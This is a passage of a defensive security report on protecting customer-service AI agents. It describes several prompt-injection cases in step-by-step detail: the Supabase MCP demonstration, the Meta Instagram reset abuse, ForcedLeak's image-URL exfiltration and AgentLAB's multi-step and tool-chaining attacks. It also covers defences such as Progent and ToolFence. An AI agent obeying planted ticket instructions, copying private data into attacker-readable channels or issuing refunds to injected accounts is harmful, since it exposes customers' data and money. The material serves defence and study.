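Customer 1041's record may contain information that customer 1041 shouldn't see, such as an employee's note about suspected fraud. OWASP lists this problem separately as broken object property level authorization, in which a person who is allowed to open a record can also access fields they shouldn't. Rapid7's *OWASP TOP 10 API Security Risks* (2023) covers the whole list.

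Tenable's travel agent also failed to restrict access to individual fields. Its lookup returned credit card details, which weren't needed to discuss a reservation. Its update action was meant for changes such as new travel dates, but it also accepted a new price, which is how the researchers got their free trip. Tenable advises companies to restrict write access to particular fields, even if that means splitting up a data store.

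The simplest protection is to leave a field out of the tool result. If `get_profile` returns only a name and a delivery address, an injection can't extract a date of birth from it.

Masking keeps the field but replaces its value with a placeholder before the model receives it. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* lists the masking settings in Salesforce. Pattern-based masking looks for text that resembles a name, email address, phone number, credit card number or several other types of data. Field-based masking covers whole fields that an administrator has labelled, for instance as confidential or health data. If only the card number field is labelled, field-based masking misses a card number that a customer types into a complaint. Pattern-based masking may miss a number in an unusual format. An administrator has to turn on masking in general before either method works,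 and should test it on the agent that customers will use.

Masking can prevent the assistant from doing its job. If customer 1041 asks "are you sending it to my new address?", the model can't answer if it sees only a placeholder. Software could insert the real address after the model writes its reply, but it would also insert the address into any other message where an injection had put the placeholder. Lahjouji and Colaco see a similar trade-off in all such methods, because a change strong enough to protect the data can also be strong enough to break the task.

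### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025, General Analysis, which tests the security of AI systems, showed what can happen when an assistant's credentials bypass row-level rules. The test used Supabase, which provides PostgreSQL databases and publishes an open-source MCP server that lets a coding assistant such as Cursor read and change a developer's database.

Pomerium, which sells access controls, describes three roles in the test. The attacker was a customer using a public support form, and row-level rules let them create only their own ticket and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but couldn't open sensitive tables. The developer's assistant connected as `service_role`, which ignores all row-level rules and can run any SQL on any table.

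*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the central part of the attack. The attacker filed a ticket containing instructions for the coding assistant to read a table called `integration_tokens` and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The database stored these instructions the same way it stores any complaint.

Later, the developer asked Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The assistant read the attacker's message and treated it as an instruction. It read the private table, which `service_role` allowed, and inserted the contents into `support_messages`, the table that holds the conversation with the customer. The attacker could then see the contents in their own ticket, because the row-level rules let customers read the messages in their own tickets.

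In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase rejects the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security and says that the database still enforces its rules. It concedes that an MCP server may run with higher privileges, as the one in the demonstration did. The two sides can both be right about the mechanism, because the database enforced its rules for the customer but the assistant used a role to which they didn't apply. Supabase adds that nobody has reported a real customer losing data this way. The planted instruction asked for a single table, not the "entire" database mentioned in the headline, although `service_role` would have allowed the assistant to read the other tables.

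If the assistant had connected with the support staff's narrower permissions, it couldn't have opened `integration_tokens`. But it could still have read other customers' tickets and written to the attacker's, so a different instruction might have made it copy those customers' complaints into the attacker's ticket.

Supabase tried putting warnings around query results and experimented with classifiers, but found that these lowered the risk without removing it. It now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data, the data of a running business. Developers can usually work with test data instead, but the shop needs real data to answer customer 1041's question about a parcel. Supabase's plans from September 2025 include tokens with separate permissions for tools and for data, which would be more useful to the shop.

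### Read-only access

A read-only connection would have stopped the Supabase attack as General Analysis designed it, because the assistant could have read the private table but not copied it into the ticket. Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended this setting, but he wanted much clearer warnings because he considers even a read-only connection an enormous risk. Supabase also names prompt injection as its main concern with read-only connections.

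In the shop, read-only access would prevent refunds and address changes. But the assistant could still read as many customers' records as before, and an attacker in the chat could receive them through `reply`.

The database itself also has to enforce the restriction. Anthropic published a PostgreSQL MCP server as a read-only reference example, but Datadog Security Labs found a flaw in it that let a caller run arbitrary SQL statements. The shop should therefore connect through a database account without write permission, so that a bug in the server program can't let a caller change data.

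### Memory and search indexes

Even if a company limits every tool to customer 1041's records, the assistant's memory can still bring in other customers' data. Some agents write notes at the end of a conversation and load them in later ones. Lahjouji and Colaco describe attacks that get an agent to reveal such notes, including records that belong to other users. To prevent this, the company would have to store each note under a customer number and load only the notes for the customer in the current session.

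A similar problem arises if the shop lets the model search an index of old tickets for solutions. Suppose customer 1041 asks about a broken kettle, and the search finds customer 2077's complaint about the same kettle model, with an address and phone number. The software has to apply the customer filter to this search too, or build the index only from answers that an employee has stripped of personal details. Ordinary files need even more care, since Lahjouji and Colaco note that they usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it.

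### Shared accounts

All of these limits depend on each identity belonging to one person. Salesforce's standard verification, for example, links the chat to a single user or contact record. If a couple share an account with the shop, both can log in and ask about every order. After a separation, one of them could ask the assistant for the other's new delivery address. Restricting the assistant to the account's records can't prevent this, because they both use that account. The shop would have to offer separate logins, and the couple would have to use them.

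A scope tied to one person's contact record is often too narrow for business customers. An office manager, for example, may need to ask about an order that a colleague placed. The shop can keep a list of who may act for which company and have the execution layer check it. The scope can then cover all the company's orders, perhaps without the colleagues' private phone numbers. Someone has to keep the list up to date so that a manager who leaves the company can no longer read its orders.

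### Staff assistants

Employees who answer customers' questions need access to many customers' records. ServiceNow's *Lookup and verify* describes a typical tool that lets staff search all contacts by name, phone number, email address or record number. The employee picks a person from the results and checks their identity, and the system adds that person to the record of the conversation.

The shop could let an employee's choice of customer determine which records the assistant can access. The employee would find customer 2077 on an ordinary search page and click on the name, and the software would limit the assistant to that customer's records until the employee closed the case. If the assistant followed a hostile instruction in the customer's ticket, it could then reach only those records. The software would also have to clear the conversation before the next case, so that the hostile text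 doesn't carry over to customer 2078.

Limiting a conversation to one customer's records doesn't work when the employee asks about many customers at once. If 300 people complained yesterday and the employee wants to know what went wrong, the assistant needs access to all 300 customers' records. A prompt injection in one ticket could then lead the assistant to collect data about the other 299. Running the assistant under the employee's own identity, as Salesforce does, keeps it from exceeding that person's permissions, but a support employee may have permission to open all 200,000 records.

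Setting a narrower limit automatically is also difficult because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, people often leave out details when they describe a task. Software given the request "look into yesterday's complaints" would have to guess which records the task requires, or read the tickets first and risk letting a hostile one influence the choice.

The shop can answer some questions by processing each ticket separately. To count the complaints that mention broken glass, it could start a separate model run for each ticket, give that run no tools, and accept only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Ordinary software would then count the answers. Malicious instructions in a ticket could make the answer for that ticket wrong but couldn't reach anyone else's data. However, if the employee wants a written summary with names and order numbers, a model has to read material from all 300 customers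 together, so limiting access to individual records can't keep their data separate.

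## What can an attacker do with a tool that is allowed?

When the shop takes the customer number from the login, an injection can no longer make `get_profile` return customer 2077's record. But the model still fills in other arguments, and some of them determine who receives money or account access. Suppose `issue_refund` takes an order number, an amount and a payout account. If a planted ticket contains the attacker's bank details, the model may propose a refund for customer 1041's real order, payable to the attacker's account. With `change_email`, the software supplies the number 1041, but the model supplies the new address. If the model takes that address from the ticket, the attacker can request a password reset and take over the account.

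An attacker can use a tool that the task already needs and change only an argument, such as a recipient or an amount. Li and colleagues call this within-tool hijacking. An allowlist that checks only tool names lets the call through.

Li and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. In 524 of them, the attack needs at least one tool that the user's task does not. In 85, the attack is within-tool, meaning that changing the arguments of tools the task already uses is enough. The other 20 fit neither group, mostly because the attack involves no tool call. Within-tool attacks make up 18 of the 240 office combinations but 42 of the 144 in banking, the closest of the four settings to paying refunds. Tool Filter did noticeably worse against within-tool attacks than against those that need an extra tool.

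### Password resets sent to strangers

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by giving Meta's support assistant an email address of their own. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that Meta had announced the assistant in December 2025 as a way to make account recovery "faster and simpler". One of its tools, High Touch Support, helps people who are locked out of their accounts and can email them a password reset link.

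Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iranian hackers published on the messaging service Telegram. It shows these steps:

1. The attacker uses a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to appear to be in or near the target's home town.
2. The attacker requests a password reset for the target's account and chooses to chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker asks the assistant to link the account to a new email address.
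4. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the attacker uses it to set a new password.

The code in the last step proved only that the attacker could read the attacker's own email.

Hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

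The attacks began around 17 April, according to a filing with Maine's attorney general cited in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026). Meta discovered them on 31 May, more than six weeks later. The flaw may have been known for longer, since Engadget cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March.

Meta switched off the tool the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the reset links the tool had sent. It also made affected users prove their identity again before they could open their accounts. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Meta's promise to compare email addresses with the account's records before it relaunches the tool.

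### A tricked chatbot or a missing check?

After hackers used Meta's AI assistant to breach thousands of Instagram accounts, Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault was in a separate code path. Because of a bug there, the system did not check whether the address someone provided matched the one on the account. Many press reports instead say that hackers fooled the assistant, including Gizmodo's *Meta says thousands of Instagram accounts were breached*, which says they "tricked" it into helping them.

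Meta describes a reset link that went to the wrong address, while the hackers' video shows the assistant linking a new address and sending a code. In both accounts, the attacker asked for something the tool was built to do, using an email address the attacker chose. None of these reports describes a hidden instruction, a forged tool result or any attempt to override the model's rules. Whittaker, who also writes that the chatbot was tricked, says the hackers succeeded "simply by asking it".

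Only Meta has described where the bug was, and it has an interest in separating its AI product from the fault. Its explanation is still plausible, because the repair it promised is to the address check. But it is a narrow defence, because Meta had connected a chat that anyone could open to a reset function that accepted any address. Even if the chat worked perfectly, the whole system gave accounts to strangers.

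A more suspicious model might have refused some of these requests, but it could not have recognised the owner's address from the conversation. Ordinary software can check exactly whether an address matches the one on the account. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots can be persuaded in the same way as human support staff. If the reset function refuses every address that isn't on the account, persuading either one won't let an attacker use a different address.

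### The number of accounts and the dispute over two-factor authentication

Meta's filing in Maine gives a total of 20,225 people. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*, Meta counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who did not use two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably opened. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Meta treats the number as an upper bound because some of these users may have reset their own passwords and logged in normally. Whittaker instead presents it as a minimum ("at least 20,225"), and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* describes it as both a maximum and a minimum.

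Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication protected people. Meta says attackers could log in only to accounts without it. The hackers who released the video also said their method failed on accounts that had it, according to Krebs on Security. But Engadget, citing security researchers, reported that attackers could take over even those accounts.

Meta's version seems more likely, because the hackers had no obvious reason to make their method sound weaker than it was. The researchers may have seen attackers reset the passwords of protected accounts and assumed that they could also log in. Nobody has published evidence that settles the question. If Engadget's report is right, the true total may be higher than 20,225, because Meta left out everyone who used two-factor authentication.

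### Rules for arguments

The check that Meta's system lacked is a rule about a single argument. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present software that applies such rules to every tool call. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions on its arguments. For a conversation about one returned order, the shop's policy might be:

```
forbid issue_refund when amount > 100
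allow  issue_refund when order == 5531 and amount <= 40
allow  list_orders
allow  reply
```

The software checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can try another way to finish the task.

In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email asks. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding the Slack tool. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts the tool to sending messages to that name.

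An attacker could try to influence these changes through the same emails. Progent therefore has a conventional program compare the old and new policies. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy would have blocked. Any other change needs approval. An injection that fools the policy-writing model can make it propose `send_email`, but the tool stays blocked unless someone approves the change.

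With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agents, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The tests were set to approve every change automatically, to imitate a careless user. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The researchers' handwritten rules stopped those attacks too.

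Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is harmless, but the shop can't. If customer 1041 asks for a $500 refund, a policy that faithfully reflects the request allows $500. Progent also lets a company write general rules, which the software checks before the policy for the individual task. If the shop wrote its $100 limit as a general rule, the limit would hold regardless of what the customer asks for. But if the general rules don't cover a call, the policy written from the request applies, so the shop would have to forbid dangerous calls explicitly.

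### One refund allowed and one refused

The same account number can be legitimate in an order record and fraudulent in a ticket, so it helps to control where a value comes from. ToolFence, the system that Li and colleagues built, does this in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate language model receives the user's request and a trusted description of the tools. It writes a list of permissions for the task.
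2. Each permission names a tool and its effect, such as reading data or making a payment. It also gives the permitted source of each sensitive argument, the stage of the task at which the call may run, and the number of times it may run.
3. Ordinary software compares every proposed call with these permissions.
4. The software stores tool results as evidence. A result can supply a value if a permission names that tool as the source, but it can't create a permission.

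An argument can come from the request, a trusted record that the software saved beforehand, or a specific field in a specific tool's output. If that tool hasn't run yet, the software refuses the call. The model can write arguments that carry no authority, such as the wording of a message.

Suppose customer 1041 has returned a kettle and writes "please refund order 5531". The assistant looks up the order and opens the ticket that contains the attacker's bank details. The table shows how the software would treat two possible calls.

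| Check | Permission | Refund to the original card | Refund to the account in the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and effect | `issue_refund`, a payment | passes | passes |
| Order number | the one in the customer's request | passes | passes |
| Amount | the price returned by `list_orders` | passes | passes |
| Payout account | the payment method returned by `list_orders` | passes | fails |
| Stage | after the warehouse has recorded the return | passes | passes |
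| Number of uses | one | passes | passes |
| Result | | runs | refused |

The software reserves the permission's single use before it makes the payment. If the payment goes through, the permission is used up. If it definitely fails, the software makes the use available again. If the connection breaks and the outcome is unclear, the use stays reserved until the shop finds out what happened. An injection therefore can't get a second refund by making the model repeat the call.

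The separate model that reviews missing permissions receives the kind of source each argument would have, but not the proposed account number. It is instructed to refuse if the agent made up a sensitive value.

### How much the argument checks contributed

Li and colleagues switched off the argument checks to measure the checks' contribution. They used Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, with attacks in the data the agent read and in its stored memory.

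| Version | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| ToolFence without argument checks | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| A language model that reviews every call | 7.0% | 42.0% |

Without the argument checks, ToolFence still stopped almost half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Adding them stopped most of the rest and lowered the task completion rate by less than one percentage point. The model that reviewed every call came close to ToolFence's success rate, but it took twice as long, and an attacker can try to manipulate it.

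In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested single calls instead of complete attacks. They collected calls that a small model, Qwen3-8B, had proposed in AgentDojo's banking tasks, and counted how many unauthorised ones the software would accept as they added checks. The percentages are out of 84 unauthorised calls.

| Checks | Unauthorised calls accepted | Number out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name only | 89.29% | 75 |
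| Also the source of each argument | 84.52% | 71 |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.24% | 38 |
| Also the number of uses | 5.95% | 5 |

The software accepted every legitimate call at all four levels. But the fall from 89% to 6% does not show how ToolFence would perform against ordinary attacks, because Li and colleagues added two kinds of violation that its checks are designed to stop. In some, the agent used a permission at the wrong stage, and the stage check stopped 33 of these calls. In others, the agent replayed a call after using up its permission, and the limit on uses stopped 33.

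If those 66 calls were the added ones, as the equal numbers suggest, only 18 unauthorised calls came from the agent's own runs. The tool name check stopped 9 of them, the source check stopped 4, and 5 passed every check. The sample is too small for a reliable rate, but it suggests that the stage and use checks did little against the attacks the model followed. They would still be useful to the shop, where a repeated refund is an obvious risk.

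### When the attacker writes the request

All five calls that passed came from the same banking task, in which the user's own request includes the attacker's account number and describes it as the account of the user's "new landlord". ToolFence treats the request as trusted, so the number has a permitted source. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limitation of checking where a value came from, because the software can't tell whether someone deceived the user into naming the account.

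In banking, the attacker must first deceive an honest user to do this, but in the shop, customer 1041 writes the request and may be the attacker. A customer who has paid with a stolen card can write "please refund order 5531 to my new account" and give their own bank account number. A system that sets its permissions from that message will allow the payment, and every later check will confirm that the account number matches the request.

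For anything that moves money or gives access, the shop therefore has to take the permitted values from its own records:

```
function issue_refund(call, session):
    order = crm.order(customer = session.customer_id,
                      number = call.order_number)
    if order is empty:
        return error("order not found")
    if not warehouse.has_return(order):
        return error("return not received")
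    if not reserve_refund(order):
        return error("refund already started")
    return payments.refund(to = order.payment_method,
                           amount = order.price)
```

The model supplies only the order number, and the function searches only customer 1041's orders. Neither the customer nor a planted ticket can change the amount or the payout account. `reserve_refund` has to check for an earlier refund and record the new one in a single step, because otherwise two simultaneous calls could both succeed. The shop has only eight tools, so a developer can write such rules by hand instead of having a model derive them from each message.

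The records must also be ones that customers can't write to. Customer 1041 can edit the delivery note, and an outsider can add text to a ticket through the contact form. A rule that accepts a payout account from `get_ticket` would therefore accept the attacker's account. The card details the payment provider stored at purchase are a much safer source.

`change_email` is harder to protect because the shop has no record of the new address. The shop can send a confirmation link to the old address and change nothing until the customer clicks it. This doesn't help customers who have lost access to the old mailbox, and Meta built its recovery tool for people in similar situations. The shop would need some other proof from these customers. Location is poor proof because the Instagram attackers could imitate it with a VPN.

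### False claims that satisfy every rule

A customer can still get a refund by falsely reporting a lost parcel, even when the refund values come from the company's records. The order is real, the amount is correct, and the money goes back to the card used for the purchase, so a shop that relies on such reports will issue the refund.

The shop can require better evidence. `issue_refund` could check the courier's system to see whether the parcel is lost instead of relying on the customer's statement or a document the customer uploads. But records don't cover everything. If a courier leaves a parcel outside a door and marks it as delivered, and someone else takes it, a strict rule denies an honest customer a refund. If the warehouse scans a returned box as received before anyone opens it, the code above refunds a dishonest customer who sent back a brick instead of the kettle.

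Shops had this problem long before they had AI assistants, and they often accept some fraud because checking is expensive. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 claims a month for lost parcels worth $40 each, and 30 of the claims are false. The false claims cost $1,200, while checking all 1,000 costs $5,000 if each check takes $5 worth of an employee's time. Even if the employee catches every false claim, checking saves money only when more than 125 of the claims are false. An assistant could increase the number of false claims, because it applies the same rule at any hour and people can share wording that works.

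Argument checks aren't meant to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Shi and colleagues exclude these attacks from their scope, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several suitable ones. Li and colleagues also find it difficult to defend against attacks closely tied to a company's own business logic.

### Attacks spread over many steps

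An attacker can also divide a harmful task into steps that each look reasonable. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 644 such attacks. One language model plans the attack, a second writes the messages or planted texts and adjusts them to the agent's behaviour, and a third judges whether the attack has succeeded.

In an attack called task injection, planted texts lead the agent from the user's task to the attacker's goal through a harmless intermediate step. For example, a user asks an agent to add an appointment to a calendar, and the attacker wants it to send an email. The first planted text gives the agent a reason to search the mailbox. The search returns a second planted text, which makes sending the email look like the next part of the job. With GPT-5.1, this gradual attack succeeded in 21.5% of cases, compared with about 2% for a single injected command.

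On AgentLAB, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate for Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%, the lowest rate of any defence Li and colleagues tested. In some of the attacks that still worked, the agent chose a false option that the attacker had planted in the records, treating it as a legitimate next action. In others, the reviewer added an overly broad permission because the planted texts had made the harmful action look necessary. A shop with fixed rules avoids the second problem, but its assistant can't handle requests that nobody anticipated.

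The 29.4% could understate the risk, because Li and colleagues replayed attacks optimised against a different model without adapting them to ToolFence. The attacks also paired a user's task with planted text, so the result is little evidence of what a hostile customer could do.

Jiang and colleagues tested hostile users separately, without ToolFence. In "intent hijacking", the user tries over several messages to persuade the agent to do the whole harmful task. In "tool chaining", the user asks for one harmless-looking tool call at a time. The last column shows task injection, the gradual attack described above.

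| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Task injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 43.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27.2% | 73.3% | 0.0% |

Newer models have replaced all three, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the exact rates. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every task injection, but texts that gradually shifted its goal succeeded in 5.3% of cases, and false entries planted in its memory succeeded in 38.8%. Through tool chaining, users could get it to carry out almost three quarters of the harmful tasks by requesting one call at a time. A model that judges each request separately has little reason to refuse any of them. Adding a safety reminder to Claude's system prompt cut the success rate of intent hijacking to 6.9%, but that of tool chaining only to 57.9%.

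Rules that check each call separately can fail in the same way. Suppose the shop lets logged-in customers change their email address without confirmation, and limits `send_email` to the address on the account. An attacker who finds customer 1041's session open on a library computer asks the assistant to change the address to their own and then email copies of all invoices. Both calls pass the checks, because the first changes only the logged-in account and the second sends the invoices only to the address on record, which is now the attacker's.

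The shop can prevent this by saving the customer's address at the start of the conversation and using the saved value for every email, much as ToolFence saves trusted records before a task begins. An attacker could still change the address in one conversation and ask for the invoices in a later one. The shop therefore also needs the confirmation from the old address, or a waiting period during which it sends a warning to the old address and nothing to the new one.

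## How does data leave through channels that are allowed?

An attacker who gets the assistant to read a record still needs a way to receive the data. When customer 1041 is the attacker, the assistant can include the data in its answer. The shop can't remove `reply`, because the assistant needs it to answer customers, and it can't restrict the recipient, because replies go to the person in the chat.

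A filter on outgoing text is little help because the same sentence can be a good answer or a leak, depending on whose data it contains. In a reply to customer 1041, "We're sending it to 14 Mill Road" is a good answer if the address is theirs, but a leak if it is customer 2077's. An attacker can also ask for the address with a space after every letter, which a filter may not recognise.

A reply can leak data even without an injection. Rankiteo's *AI Workflow Identity Hijacking Lets Attackers Steal Sensitive Data Without Prompt Injection* summarises research by Noma Labs, part of Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Attackers send routine requests to a support inbox or web form, and the AI workflow replies with confidential data because its authorisation check is faulty. Meta's password resets had a similar weakness. Limiting the tools to customer 1041's records also prevents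 this kind of leak.

### Email, links and images

If `send_email` accepts any recipient, it is the obvious channel for an outsider who has planted text in a ticket and can't see the reply. A list of permitted email domains would hardly restrict it, because customers and attackers use the same few public mail providers. A tool that can email only the address on the account closes this channel.

Data can also leave through links and images, which are easier to miss. A web address can contain data after a question mark, as in `logo.png?d=14+Mill+Road`. When a browser requests that image, it sends the whole address to the server, which can log it even if the image doesn't exist. A link works the same way but needs a click, whereas browsers normally load images automatically.

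Suppose the shop's chat window displays formatted text, including images. The planted ticket contains an instruction to end the answer with a logo from the attacker's server and to put the customer's address in the image's URL. The model calls only `get_ticket`, `get_profile` and `reply`, all for customer 1041, so removing `send_email` would not prevent the leak. When the chat window requests the image, it sends the URL to the attacker's server. The customer sees an answer with a broken image, and the attacker finds the customer's address in the server log.

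PromptArmor lists further variants that work when a web page displays an agent's output as HTML. A frame or a background picture can trigger the same request as an image. Injected HTML can also draw a fake login screen over the chat to trick the customer into giving the attacker a password.

The shop can display the model's answers as plain text and have its own software add any order links. It has to treat emails the same way, because even an email sent to the correct customer can contain an image that loads from an attacker's server.

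### Fields that an outsider can read later

In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant copied a private table into a support ticket, and the attacker read it there. The same could happen with the shop's staff assistant if it had a tool for adding comments to tickets. An employee might ask it to update everyone who complained about a kettle, and an instruction in the attacker's ticket could make it copy the other customers' phone numbers into that ticket. The attacker could then read the numbers by viewing their own ticket on the website, which customers are allowed to do.

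Salesforce now treats this kind of tool as sensitive. According to its *Security Advisories*, in August 2025 it began requiring confirmation for the standard action that adds a case comment, along with actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password.

Any tool argument that the model can fill with free text may leak data if an outsider later sees it. A delivery note appears on the courier's screen, and a refund reason may appear on a bank statement. Where a few fixed phrases are enough, the shop can limit the model to choosing one instead of writing its own.

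### ForcedLeak

Noma's ForcedLeak attack, published in September 2025, used an image to get data out of Salesforce's Agentforce. Nytro (2025) reposts the company's full report in *ForcedLeak*. The researchers first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "orange", so they knew it would accept questions unrelated to Salesforce. They then looked for a field with enough room for instructions. In Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form, the name, company and email fields hold 40 to 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000.

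The attack then took four steps:

1. The researchers submitted the form with a list of questions in the description. Some were harmless, but one asked for the email addresses of the company's leads. The last item asked for an image at the end of the answer, with those email addresses in the image's web address.
2. Playing the part of an employee, they asked the agent to check the new lead, answer its questions and draft an email with the results.
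3. The agent looked up the leads' email addresses in the CRM and wrote them into the image's web address.
4. The browser tried to load the image, which sent the email addresses to the researchers' server.

The browser should have blocked the last step because Salesforce's site sent it a Content Security Policy, which includes a list of the domains from which a page may load images. The list had more than 20 entries, but the registration of one domain had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. The browser checked only whether the domain was on the list, so it sent the data to the new owners. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, using a trusted domain also gave the attack a good chance of staying undetected.

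The Hacker News gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10. Noma warns that an attacker could expose the CRM database, but the demonstration asked only for leads' email addresses. The employee's request in step 2 also made the attack easier. Noma describes it as a standard business request, but it included an explicit instruction to answer the lead's questions, and Noma presents it as the final, optimised wording. A plain request to summarise the lead might not have worked.

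The same list also allowed images from a commercial image-hosting service and from any address under Amazon's cloud domain, where anyone can rent storage. An attacker might have been able to collect data there without buying the expired domain, though Noma doesn't report trying this.

### Salesforce's fix and what it leaves open

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce regained control of the domain. It also corrected the list of image sources and then introduced a second control called Trusted URLs, as Willison (2025) explains in *ForcedLeak*. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* gives 8 September as the start of enforcement. Since then, administrators have had to list every outside domain their agents need, or functions that depend on an unlisted domain may stop working.

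Trusted URLs is a destination allowlist, a list of the only places data may go. According to PromptArmor, software replaces every unlisted web address in an agent's answer with a placeholder before the answer appears in the chat inside Salesforce's web app. The browser then can't request images from those addresses, and the employee can't click links to them. This works even if the injection has completely taken over the model.

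The list only restricts data leaving through web addresses in the chat's displayed answer. PromptArmor points out that Salesforce has many other AI features, and that an agent's tool calls need other defences. PipeLeak, for example, sent its data by email, so removing web addresses from the displayed answer would not have stopped it.

The list also has to be narrow. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, a setup guide for a related product, uses the Google Docs domain as its example of an address to add. Anyone can publish documents and forms on that domain, though a company that keeps its files there may have to add it. PromptArmor advises against entries that cover sites with user-generated content and recommends blocking images from a trusted domain unless the company needs them.

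ForcedLeak showed that a domain can change owners while staying on the allowlist. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that Aim Labs disclosed earlier in 2025, an allowed domain relayed the data to the attacker. Renewing every registration on time would have prevented the $5 purchase in ForcedLeak but would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the relaying domain's owner had not changed. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak is a variant of EchoLeak and that many other agent platforms are susceptible.

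A stricter control compares complete addresses instead of domains. If an address existed before the model read any private data, it can't contain that data. Glean, which makes a workplace search assistant, lets administrators trust links that a tool returned to the model. But in the shop, `get_ticket` returns whatever links the attacker wrote. The attacker could include 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and have the model display the ones that spell customer 1041's postcode. Each request would reveal one character, even though the model hadn't changed any of the addresses. The shop should accept only links that its own software created.

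### Two harmless tools

An assistant can leak customer data by combining two allowed tools, such as one that reads a profile and one that sends a message. A developer who reviews the tools one at a time may approve both, because the first can't send data and the second can't look it up. The leak occurs when the model copies the result of the first call into an argument of the second, and a check that examines each call separately misses it.

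The shop's tools fall into two groups:

| Tools | Bring in text from outsiders | Open private data | Send or change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_profile`, `list_orders`, `search_customers`, `get_ticket` | yes | yes | no |
| `issue_refund`, `change_email`, `send_email`, `reply` | no | no | yes |

All 16 pairs of a tool from the first row and a tool from the second have all three properties. The assistant needs such a pair to answer "where is my order?", so a rule that banned dangerous combinations by tool name would make the assistant unusable for the shop.

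### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison calls ForcedLeak a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside. Paz blamed the same combination for Capsule's two attacks. The practical advice is to remove at least one, because an attacker needs all three to steal data through an injection.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

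- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than the last part of Willison's trifecta, since it includes actions such as refunds that do damage without revealing anything. If a task needs all three properties and can't continue in a new session with an empty context, the agent must not work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable check.

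Meta uses an email assistant to illustrate the three possible pairs. An assistant that can access private data and communicate externally (B and C) reads mail only from trusted senders, so a spammer's text never reaches it. One that reads untrusted input and can communicate externally (A and C) has no access to a real mailbox, so it has no private mail to leak. One that reads untrusted input and can access private data (A and B) reads all mail, but sends new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change pairs during a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

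The shop can't fully adopt any of these pairs. It can't remove A, because strangers write the chat messages and many of the tickets, or C, because the assistant has to answer. It can't remove B entirely either, because customer service needs some private data. Meta's rule treats access to one customer's record the same as access to 200,000, but the number of records the assistant can reach is the most important thing the shop can control.

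It helps to apply the rule to each possible attacker separately, counting only data the attacker is not allowed to see and channels the attacker can read. The following table assumes that the shop takes the customer number from the login, displays replies as plain text and sends email only to the address on the account.

| Attacker | How their text gets in | Data in reach that they may not see | Channel they can read |
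|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1041, in the chat | chat, order notes | none | `reply` |
| Outsider who filled in the contact form | ticket | customer 1041's records | none |
| Outsider whose ticket a staff assistant reads with 299 others | ticket | 299 customers' records | their own ticket, if the assistant can add comments |

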